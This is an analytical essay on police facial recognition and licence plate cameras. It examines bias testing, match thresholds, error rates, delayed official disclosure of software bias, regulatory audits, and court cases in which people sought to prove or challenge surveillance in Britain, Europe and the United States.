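How much this matters depends on whether the person walking past is on the watchlist. The laboratory reasoned that a false alert is usually worse than a missed identification, because it can send a police officer after somebody innocent. For people on the watchlist, the gap means unequal enforcement. If 100 Black and 100 White people wanted for the same offence walked past the vans, the police would find about ten more of the Black suspects. Bland told Wilding and Booth that this "warrants further investigation" (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds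 racial bias*).

The overall identification rates are harder to reconcile. The laboratory's subjects had posed for high-quality reference photographs under even indoor lighting and walked past the cameras on bright summer days. Real watchlists include old custody pictures and snapshots from families, and the Cambridge test took place in February. These differences could account for some of the gap between 89 and 51 percent, but neither the force nor its advisers have published an explanation.

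The Essex Centre for Data Analytics' *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record the independent committee's advice to ask both research teams together why their results differed. The force later wrote that it had adopted the committee's recommendations, but neither that account nor the revised assessment mentions a joint discussion. Jennings describes the advice only as "balancing the results" of the two studies.

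The revised assessment is also incomplete on false alerts. Jennings writes that the Cambridge study found no disparity in incorrect identifications. According to Wilding and Booth, the researchers noted that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only one in four of the sample, and thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each false alert had a one in four chance of involving a Black person, the probability of four or more out of six would be:

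15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 4 percent

Six cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since the actors walked past repeatedly and one person's face could have caused several of the errors. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, a digest of another news report, indicates that the researchers called the finding suggestive but not conclusive. An equality assessment should still mention such a finding, with that caveat.

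The sections on individual groups also fail to reflect the evidence. Under "Sex", Jennings cites "social observation" that women change their appearance more than men, but omits the measured gap between men and women. Under "Ethnicity", the background research describes software that performs poorly on Black people, the reverse of what both Essex tests found.

### Back on the street

Essex revised its policy and resumed deployments in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55. Essex Police acknowledges on its website that the Cambridge researchers suggested a lower one. The police service's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7 percent more people but might not be worth the extra false alarms.

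The force had also asked Corsight to fix the software. Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity and was working on more improvements. Unless somebody repeats the Cambridge test on the updated software, the evidence for that reduction is again the supplier's word.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's announcement that the first 22 deployments after the pause led to 57 arrests, with no false matches among 353,000 faces. That is a good record on false alerts, but the figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed or which groups they belonged to.

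The website attributes all four earlier false alerts to poor-quality images, but according to Jennings, the picture behind the 23 August alert was of reasonable quality. The picture behind the 26 August alert, of a missing child in profile, was more than twice the recommended file size. The software gave that match a score of 75, so none of the thresholds under discussion would have prevented the alert.

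### New York's generic policies

New York City tried to get similar information about every surveillance technology its police use. Under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020, the police must publish an "impact and use policy" for each one. The policy must cover what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data and who else can see it. For a new technology, the police must publish a draft at least 90 days before use and invite comments, but the council doesn't get a vote on whether they can use it.

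The law also required the city's inspector general for the police to audit compliance. In a 2022 report, the inspector general found that the police's published policies mostly met the letter of the law but often reused the same general language. The police had grouped different technologies under a single policy and identified outside agencies with access to the data only by broad category. A New Yorker could learn from a policy that other law enforcement agencies might receive data, but not whether those agencies included immigration authorities.

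The law was partly at fault because it required the police to disclose any unequal effects of their policy on different groups, but not those of the technology. The police could therefore write about their rules against discrimination without examining whether their facial recognition software made more mistakes with some faces than with others. Essex's assessment was poor, but the equality duty at least required the force to look at the software.

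In 2025 the council amended the law to address several of these complaints. The police must now write separate policies for distinct technologies and name the outside agencies that receive data. They must also give the city's investigators an itemised list of their surveillance technologies and audit their use of facial recognition. The list may be the most valuable of these requirements, because an inspector can compare it with the published policies to see what they omit.

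### Assessing a system after buying it

Critics of impact assessments often say that agencies assess themselves, and do so after deciding to buy. The Essex case supports much of this criticism. Jennings gives the assessment's start date as 9 August 2024, nine days after the period set aside for procurement and testing had ended. The force had not ignored equality before August 2024, since an earlier version of the assessment existed from April 2023, when it was preparing a trial. But by August 2024 it had a supplier and vans, so an unfavourable assessment would have been expensive.

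The author was not independent either, because Jennings is also the officer who authorises deployments and approves watchlists. The consultation record includes a session with thirty secondary school pupils and gives the result as "No negative feedback".

But a written claim gives outsiders something to test, even when its author is biased. Because Essex Police had written down a threshold and a reason for it, Big Brother Watch could trace the figure to another company's software. Computer Weekly could look up the bias differential in NIST's data. Neither could have done much to test a spokesperson's assurance that the force took fairness seriously. Under *Bridges*, a gap in a force's enquiries can itself be unlawful, which gives outsiders a legal reason to look for one.

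This reply works only for assessments that make specific claims and are available to the public. Essex's assessment made specific claims, but it became public only after an information request. New York's police published theirs, but in language too general to contradict. Essex now publishes its revised assessment and both studies, so readers can see that they disagree.

The checking also happens late. Essex could have hired the 188 actors before August 2024 and had the results before it scanned any shoppers. None of the British rules clearly required it to, and Jennings notes that no national test was mandatory. The ICO now wants all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the software or from who is on the watchlist.

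Essex has promised to review its alerts every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, but it does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. If a third of the alerts concerned Black people, the review could not show whether the software had found them more easily than other people or they made up a third of the list.

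## Can outsiders find out how often a system is wrong?

Outsiders rarely have hired actors and access to police vans, as the Cambridge researchers did in Essex, so they usually have to judge a system's errors from the figures officials publish.

### What a tester needs

Facial recognition makes two kinds of mistake. In a false alert, the software reports a match with the wrong person. In a missed match, it fails to report somebody who is on the list. Each has its own rate:

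False alert rate = false alerts / people who pass and are not on the watchlist

Miss rate = missed matches / people who pass and are on the watchlist

Police can estimate the false alert rate, because the cameras count faces and an officer who stops someone can usually check who they are. They can't calculate the miss rate from ordinary use, because they don't know how many wanted people walked by.

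A tester who wants to measure both needs the exact software version in use, the threshold, the database and an accurate record of who passed. Britain's Police National Database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, from 2020, although Cognitec had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A test of the newer version would have revealed little about the searches police were running.

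The size of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts because the software compares each face with every image on it. In the parliamentary answer *Biometrics*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2026) gave a laboratory result for live facial recognition of one false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 images, or one error in 60 million comparisons. If errors are spread evenly, the same software would produce one false alert per 60,000 people with a watchlist of 1,000.

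### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 80 percent of those ten, and it gives a false alert for one in every 10,000 of the others:

10 × 0.8 = 8 true alerts

99,990 / 10,000 ≈ 10 false alerts

The software raises no alert for 99.99 percent of innocent passers-by, but ten of its 18 alerts are wrong because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by about 10,000 to one. If 100 wanted people had passed instead of ten, the same software would have produced 80 true alerts and still about ten false ones.

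The British Transport Police's trial of live facial recognition at London stations is an extreme case. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *Metro* (2026). The false alert rate was more than 30 times lower than in the example above, but every alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

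The Metropolitan Police had a similarly low false alert rate with much better results. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and more than 2,100 arrests in all, so most of the force's alerts must have been right. An auditor also needs the number of true alerts, because the false alert rate alone would not have shown that the system did better on London's streets than in its stations.

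### What a higher threshold costs

Police can reduce false alerts by raising the match threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off for the Police National Database, which officers use for retrospective searches.

The laboratory used photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in its test of the Essex software. It searched for them among about 180,000 police custody images, 3,513 times with the volunteer's own custody-style picture included and 3,914 times without it. Because the testers knew whether the right answer was there, they could count both kinds of mistake:

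| Match threshold | Person in the database: search missed them | Person not in the database: search returned a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another seven in every 100 people who are in the database. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds fewer than one more in every 100, but makes wrong results 12 times as common.

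The errors also fell very unevenly:

| Group | Search returned a stranger, at 0.80 | Search found the person, at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Women | 3.8% | 92.9% |
| Men | 1.5% | 90.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

People under 42 were also more likely than older people to set off a wrong result. At 0.90, no group set off a wrong result, but the software found Black people less often than White people, and White people less often than Asian people.

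In a retrospective search, a wrong result mainly endangers the stranger whose custody picture comes up. That stranger is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the searched image, so whom the police search for affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory estimated who the wrong top candidates would be at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men would be the largest group, at 29 percent, although they made up about 69 percent of the arrests. Black women would make up 9 percent, compared with 1 percent of the arrests.

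The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software does. Its figures support that, but in the same figures Black women have nine times their share of the errors.

### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes a database of about 19 million custody images, which police search by face around 25,000 times a month. The search software had shown signs of bias well before the laboratory's report. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The department commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023.

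In September 2024 police leaders learned that the test had found bias. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The threshold was lowered again the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Council documents show that the higher setting had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 percent to 14 percent. One document recorded the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

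It is tempting to read the fall as the loss of three-quarters of the useful matches, but a potential match may be a stranger. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and the laboratory's error rates applied to real searches. Nearly all the potential matches at that setting would then have been correct. Since the software finds 91.9 percent of people who are in the database at 0.90, the share of searches for such people would have been:

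14 / 0.919 ≈ 15 percent

At the lower threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned somebody, but no more than 15 could have found the right person. At least 41 would therefore have returned only the wrong people, so with a higher threshold the police would mostly have lost bad leads.

The forces can fairly reply that the laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. A correct match from a blurred shop camera could score well below 0.90, so the higher threshold would have hidden it. To tell how many real leads the police lost, an outsider would need to know how many of the potential matches investigators later confirmed.

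The threshold now in use is also secret. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to give it to Wilding and Boffey. But the Home Office did publish that, at the police's setting, the software finds more than 99 percent of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate fits any threshold of about 0.80 or lower, so the rate of wrong results could be 3 percent, 33 percent or higher still. This secrecy is hard to justify, since a suspect who learned the threshold could do little with it.

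The problem might be worse than even the right row of the table shows. The national database is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's, so a search has many more chances to turn up a lookalike unless officers narrow it first.

### Who knew about the bias?

The public heard about the test's findings about 20 months after the Home Office did. The policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*, gave Parliament the dates for Home Office officials and ministers. Wilding and Boffey reported when police chiefs were told, and the regulator gave its own date in a statement:

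| Date | Who learned of the bias |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Home Office officials |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers |
| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office |
| 4 December 2025 | The public |

The Home Office published the test alongside a consultation on expanding facial recognition, but did not mention that police had raised the threshold and then lowered it. Wilding and Boffey revealed this the following week, using police chiefs' documents they had seen. Their article does not explain how they got the documents, so other researchers cannot repeat the method.

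The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", despite the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". Police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, also complained. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* quotes them as saying that "Policing cannot be left to mark its own homework".

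The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought new software, which showed no significant bias in independent tests at suitable settings. In February 2026 that software was still awaiting trials with the police. The department also described the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances". If that means searches for people who are not in the database, the circumstances may be common, since they would cover 85 of every 100 searches on the assumptions above.

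Its main defence was that a trained operator and then an investigator check every potential match, and that police need other evidence before acting. These checks must catch many errors. But the software's wrong candidates are people who resemble the suspect, and those are the errors a human is most likely to accept. The laboratory did not test the human checks. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match.

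### What a deployment table can show

The Home Office has been more open about a small trial of its own. In November 2025 it used live facial recognition at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, to look for people wanted by immigration officers. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) gives the date, duration, number of cameras, watchlist size, threshold, faces seen, alerts, interventions and arrests for each of eight sessions, one of which lasted four minutes.

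The table lets anyone check the department's conclusions. The cameras saw 7,512 faces and gave two alerts, both correct, one of which led to an arrest or similar outcome. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, the target was a false alert rate of 0.1 percent. At exactly that rate, Holyhead should have had seven or eight false alerts:

7,512 × 0.001 ≈ 7.5

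Having no false alerts is strong evidence that the system beat its target, but much weaker evidence that it was very accurate. At the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, the Home Office could have expected about one false alert, and would by luck have had none more than a quarter of the time.

The table has no column for missed matches. Most sessions used a watchlist of about 4,867 people, and if 20 of them had boarded ferries unrecognised, the published figures would be the same. The Home Office could estimate the miss rate by adding a few volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras in every session.

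Officers also don't always find out whether an alert was right, because the person may walk away first. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) therefore separates confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones. On 29 December 2025, for instance, the force scanned 34,400 faces in the city centre and had 11 alerts, of which it confirmed ten as true. The register also records what officers did after alerts. On 19 December, all 14 alerts were correct, but officers took no action on seven.

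The Holyhead table doesn't give anyone's ethnicity either. The Metropolitan Police gave ethnicity for false alerts in their 2025 annual report, and eight out of ten involved Black people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force's view that the sample was very small and any imbalance "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on who walked past. If half the people scanned had been Black, the chance of eight or more out of ten would have been:

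(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5 percent

If a quarter had been Black, the rate would have been about one in 2,400. The Met's claim therefore holds only if the crowd was close to half Black or there is some other explanation, such as watchlists with many Black people on them. Publishing the racial make-up of the watchlists and an estimate for the crowds would let outsiders judge.

### What did the regulator's audits find?

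The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has access that journalists lack, and in 2025 it began auditing police forces that use facial recognition, starting with South Wales and Gwent. ICO (2025) reported "a high level of assurance" that the two forces' procedures complied with data protection law. It also said that its audits are reviews of governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology".

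That limit mattered because an audit of training, paperwork and retention periods was unlikely to reveal bias in the software. The audit covered retrospective as well as live facial recognition, and the Home Office says every force has operators who search the national database. When the regulator published its reassuring summary in August 2025, police chiefs had known about the bias in that database's software for 11 months, but the regulator did not know about it.

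The public saw only an executive summary of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audit of police facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports 17 recommendations, two of them high priority, but the summary gave only their priority and whether they concerned live or retrospective use. A resident of Cardiff could learn that something important needed fixing, but not what. The ICO had also agreed the scope beforehand with the two police forces it audited.

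In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published audits of the Essex and Leicestershire police forces. The ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) states that the force consented to the audit. Leicestershire's force had used retrospective searches since 2015. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance there. The ICO recommended better technical training for the Leicestershire force's data protection staff.

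The overall report, in August 2026, was less reassuring than the first audit. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that it made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The weaknesses included unclear responsibilities, poor records of where images came from, and too little checking for accuracy and bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. This is worrying because bystanders have no chance of noticing a retrospective search.

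The regulator had said in August 2025 that it would also audit the Metropolitan Police. South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire are four of the five forces, so the Met may be the fifth, but neither Winson nor Infosecurity Magazine names it or gives any findings about London.

### When is an official inspector enough?

Some tests need an official body, because nobody should give campaigners 19 million custody photographs, many of people who were never convicted, to test the police's software. The National Physical Laboratory was able to use real custody images under controlled conditions, and it produced far better evidence about errors than any leak or information request has.

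But the Home Office had commissioned the work, and the public had to wait for the department to publish it. The Information Commissioner's Office could publish in its own name, but it did not test the software. An inspector is an adequate substitute for public access only if it can test the software, publish its own findings, and see internal test results without waiting for the police to mention them.

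Even then, the public needs enough detail to check the inspector's reasoning. Publishing the threshold, the size of the database, the error rates by group and the text of the recommendations would not reveal anyone's face. The laboratory's report includes nearly all of this except the threshold the police use, so outsiders can dispute the Home Office's summary of it, which they couldn't do if they had only a rating of "high assurance".

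The Home Office has since asked the police inspectorate, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, to investigate whether the bias in the national database affected anyone. The inspection was due to begin by the end of March 2026. Inspectors can open case files that journalists can't, and could trace a wrong match from the search to a police visit to someone's home. In France, inspectors with similar access could not reconstruct how officers had used BriefCam. The British inspectors will have the same difficulty if forces kept no record of the people they questioned and then ruled out.

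## Can a person find out they were watched, and challenge it?

Someone whose custody photograph comes up in a British police search may get a visit from an officer and never hear that software suggested their name. To challenge the search in court, they would normally have to show that it happened and that it harmed them, but the police hold the only record of it, if there is one. A lawsuit can force the police to open their files, but a judge may dismiss it before then because the person lacks the evidence in those files. A few American drivers have found evidence of searches without suing, because their license plates appeared in search logs that police departments failed to redact. Most people have to rely on the courts, a data protection law or a prosecution.

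### How much proof do courts want at the start?

In American federal courts, a claimant must first establish standing by showing an injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The challengers often spoke to likely targets, and some had begun flying overseas to meet their contacts in person.

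The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in 2013, because a future injury must be "certainly impending". The claimants could only guess that the government would target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up the claimants' own conversations. The cost of the flights did not count, since people cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid one they fear.

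The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in *Zakharov v. Russia* in 2015. Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor in St Petersburg, complained that Russian law made mobile networks install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his. The court still accepted that the law itself interfered with his privacy, because it could affect him as a mobile phone user and Russia gave people no effective way to find out about surveillance and challenge it. Russians generally learned of an interception only if prosecutors used it against them. In a country with effective remedies, he would have had to show why he in particular might be at risk.

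The Supreme Court had a serious reason for its caution. If judges made the government say whether it was watching each claimant, a terrorist could find out by filing a lawsuit. But that reason is much weaker for a roadside camera that photographs everybody, because telling drivers that it recorded their cars doesn't reveal who is under suspicion.

### Proving a face search that left no record

Nikolay Glukhin had to prove that the police had used facial recognition on him, a more specific claim than Zakharov's. On 23 August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram. A week later officers stopped him in the metro and, by his account, told him that the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating alone without notifying the authorities.

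The case file contained screenshots from Telegram and metro footage, but no document about facial recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, in July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless accepted that the police had used it. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The police began with pictures of a man whose name they did not know, and identified him within days.
2. The Russian government offered no other explanation for this, and its arguments implicitly accepted that the police had used the technology.
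3. Public reports described many other cases in which Russian police had used facial recognition to identify protesters.
4. Russian law did not require the police to record a search or to tell the person about it, so Glukhin could hardly be expected to produce a record.

The missing record counted against the state because of the fourth step. Russia had chosen not to require a record, and if the court had insisted on seeing one, any government could have defeated such claims by keeping no logs. If the police had kept a complete log and it had no entry for Glukhin, that would have been good evidence for their side.

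The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression because it had used a highly intrusive technology against a peaceful protester over a minor offence. They awarded him €9,800 in damages. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments, so he was unlikely to be paid.

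The court called its acceptance of the facts exceptional, and the argument would help fewer people than it might seem to. Glukhin's quick identification was hard to explain without facial recognition. If the police had arrested him after three months, they could plausibly have said an informer had recognised him.

### Asking the police for your own data

Europeans can also ask an organisation what data it holds about them. A 2016 EU directive on law enforcement data covers requests to the police, and Britain has kept an equivalent in its Data Protection Act. The police should say whether they hold data on the person asking and, if so, what it is, why they have it, who has received it and how long they will keep it.

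The police can refuse to answer if doing so would obstruct an investigation, make it harder to prevent or detect crime, endanger public or national security, or harm someone else's rights. The refusal has to be necessary and proportionate. But they can withhold their reasons, or decline to say whether they hold any information, if explaining would defeat the purpose of refusing.

The person can then ask the data protection regulator to check on their behalf. The regulator may see the file, but the law requires it to tell the person only that it has made the necessary checks and that they can go to court. A person could get the same answer whether the police had no file, a lawful file, or an unlawful one that the regulator made them correct.

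In 2016 the Belgian authorities refused a man a security clearance because he had attended ten demonstrations. He asked the police data regulator to look into what the police held on him, and it replied that it had carried out the checks. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can challenge such an answer in court, and that the judge must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind it. This partly solves the circular problem, because the judge can read a file that the claimant can't.

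Even a police force willing to answer a request for facial recognition data may have little to disclose. British forces say they delete the face data of passers-by who do not match the watchlist almost immediately, so a shopper who walked past a facial recognition van would usually get nothing. A driver's request is easier to answer because police can search for records of the car by its plate number, if those records still exist.

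The best-known test of these rights had fairly discouraging results. For *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017), Clive Norris and colleagues sent 184 requests for their personal data to public and private organisations in ten European countries, and in 43 percent of cases they did not get it. They tested mostly ordinary record-keepers, such as banks, shops and local authorities, before the present EU rules took effect. Organisations may have improved since, but police have more grounds for refusing than shops do, so a request about a police search could well be less likely to succeed.

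### What two Norfolk drivers learned by suing

Schmidt and Arrington sued Norfolk in October 2024 without any record of their own sightings. Standing was easier for them than for the claimants in *Clapper*, because Norfolk's cameras photograph nearly every car that passes and nobody has to choose a target first. Institute for Justice's *Judge Rules Lawsuit Challenging Norfolk’s Use of Flock Cameras Can Proceed* (2025) reports that Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead in February 2025. The city then had to hand over data about their cars:

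| | Schmidt | Arrington |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings by Norfolk's own cameras | 475 | 324 |
| Sightings by all Flock readers in the region | 526 | 849 |
| Regional sightings per day | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Average time between sightings, according to the city's expert | 47.5 minutes | 49.5 minutes |
| Average distance between sightings, according to the city's expert | 3.5 miles | 2.5 miles |

The data cover about four and a half months, from 19 February to early July 2025. A driver who got the same kind of data through a records request would have seen about 30 days of it, because that was how long Norfolk then kept sightings. Asking only Norfolk about its own cameras would also have misled Arrington, who lives in neighbouring Portsmouth. Readers outside the city's system accounted for 62 percent of her sightings:

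(849 − 324) / 849 ≈ 62 percent

Schmidt told NBC that "the creepiness level just went straight up", according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). But the counts show only what the cameras collected, not whether an officer looked at any of it.

On 27 January 2026, Davis ruled that the two had standing to challenge the collection and storage of their data, but that the cameras did not amount to a search. According to Soyfer and Frommer, he held that surveillance becomes a search only when it catalogues "the whole, or nearly the whole, of a person's movements".

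Davis was applying two earlier rulings, which The Record says he cited frequently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for historical phone location records, even though those records only placed a phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Virginia, ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft that photographed the whole city. People appeared as blurred dots, and the planes could not follow them at night or indoors.

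The disagreement in Norfolk was therefore about how much the gaps matter. The city's expert, a labour economist named Valentin Estevez, stressed how sporadic the sightings were. Before calculating his averages, he discarded about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete, although Flock's software can still find a car from a partial plate. The drivers' expert, the mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, estimated that police could work out at least part of the route for 55 percent of trips in the city, from the stretch between the first camera and the last. He also pointed out that people repeat their journeys. Suppose somebody makes six regular trips, each with a 55 percent chance of being reconstructible. The chance that police could reconstruct at least one is:

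1 − 0.45⁶ ≈ 99 percent

Higdon-Topaz's model gave 99.4 percent for one trip and 77.9 percent for at least three. My simpler calculation treats the trips as independent, but they aren't for someone who lives in a part of town with few cameras.

Both experts could be right, since Estevez measured what the data miss between sightings and Higdon-Topaz estimated what weeks of data reveal. Higdon-Topaz's estimate seems closer to what people fear from a searchable database. A police data consultant working for the drivers' side examined their records and could infer when Schmidt went to the supermarket, and when Arrington visited her father on a day with 14 sightings. He acknowledged that these inferences were not certain.

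Davis wrote that the answer could change as the cameras grew in number and capability, WHRO reports in *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026). According to the article, the police chief had told the city council in 2024 of plans for more than 230 cameras.

The drivers filed their main appeal brief with the Fourth Circuit on 13 April 2026. They argue that the court's Baltimore ruling did not require surveillance to capture nearly everything. A week later, the ACLU and EFF filed a brief supporting them (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*). The appeal is still pending.

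### Judges disagree about warrants

In June 2026, after Davis ruled, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of historical phone locations held by technology companies. Judge Sara Hill relied on that decision on 1 October when she threw out plate reader evidence against Melisa Kyle, who was accused of trafficking methamphetamine (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). A deputy had looked up Kyle's car without a warrant and received a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill found no apparent reason for the search except that the car had a California plate.

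The following month, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). He refused to exclude plate reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, citing an earlier ruling that drivers on public roads cannot reasonably expect their movements to be private.

Neither decision binds other courts. A third criminal case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, had reached the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, by November. EFF and the ACLU have asked that court to require a warrant, as Crocker (2026) explains in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2026) argues that recent cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. The Norfolk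 drivers' chances have probably improved since January, because the Fourth Circuit has to follow *Chatrie*. But Schmidt and Arrington sued over collection, and a court could require a warrant to search a month of someone's sightings while still letting cities collect them.

### Allegations of retaliation in Georgia

In a lawsuit filed on 8 October 2026, Tyler Murkerson alleges that sheriff's deputies in Coweta County, Georgia, looked up his car on Flock's nationwide network for months while he was suing the sheriff over an earlier arrest. None of his claims has been proved. Torpey (2026), in *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*, lists the defendants as Flock, the county, Sheriff Lenn Wood, two of the sheriff's employees and three unidentified operators. Murkerson also believes that officers physically followed him.

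The lawsuit is the second over this sheriff's office's use of Flock, according to WSB-TV's *Man says sheriff’s office used Flock against him in retaliation for lawsuit* (2026). Three employees in the same county had resigned during an audit of their searches, but their resignations do not show that anyone searched for Murkerson improperly.

If the search log supports his claim, Murkerson will have a more specific complaint than Schmidt or Arrington, because he can point to searches for his own car. The log should show who ran them and when, but probably not why.

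Murkerson also wants to represent everyone whose vehicle Georgia police looked up on Flock without recording an investigative reason. An expert with unredacted logs could list those vehicles fairly easily by looking for blank or meaningless entries. Most of the drivers have no way of knowing they belong to the group, so they could not have sued on their own.

Other people find out because an officer accuses them. In Colorado, Chrisanna Elser received a criminal summons in 2025 in what she says was a mistaken theft case that relied on Flock's cameras. She knew whom to sue only because of the summons. ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026) reports that she has sued the officer, Flock and others.

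### What a defendant can demand

Kyle could challenge the plate search because it was part of the case against her. A facial recognition search is easier to leave out of the prosecution's case. The software returns a possible match, a detective puts that person's photograph in a line-up, and a witness picks it. The prosecution can present the witness's identification without mentioning the software.

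*State v. Arteaga* shows what a defendant can get when the search is known. After an armed robbery at a shop in New Jersey in 2019, local detectives sent security footage to the New York police, whose facial recognition search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, the trial judge refused, and in June 2023 an appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose them. They included:

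- the software's name, maker and version, and its error rates
- the original image and every edited copy, with a description of the edits
- the other candidates the software returned, with their ranks and scores
- the database the police searched
- the analyst's report and qualifications

The court reasoned that a fair trial required this because Arteaga could use it to question the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation and argue that someone else was guilty. If the software had returned another man with nearly the same score, a jury might wonder why the police never showed the witnesses his picture. Edits to the image could also matter, because an analyst who brightens a face or fills in a hidden part may change which people it resembles. The decision guides courts in New Jersey, but defendants who are never told about the search won't know to cite it.

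Robert Williams learned by accident that facial recognition had identified him as a suspect. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. The Michigan State Police had run a blurred still from the shop's camera through facial recognition, which matched it to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him from a line-up. When detectives showed Williams the still, he held it next to his face to show it wasn't him. Williams recalls one of them replying that the computer must have got it wrong.

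Williams sued with the ACLU's help, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before showing a witness that person's photograph. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The audit was the part of the settlement most likely to help other people, because it included suspects who had not learned from a detective that police had used facial recognition.

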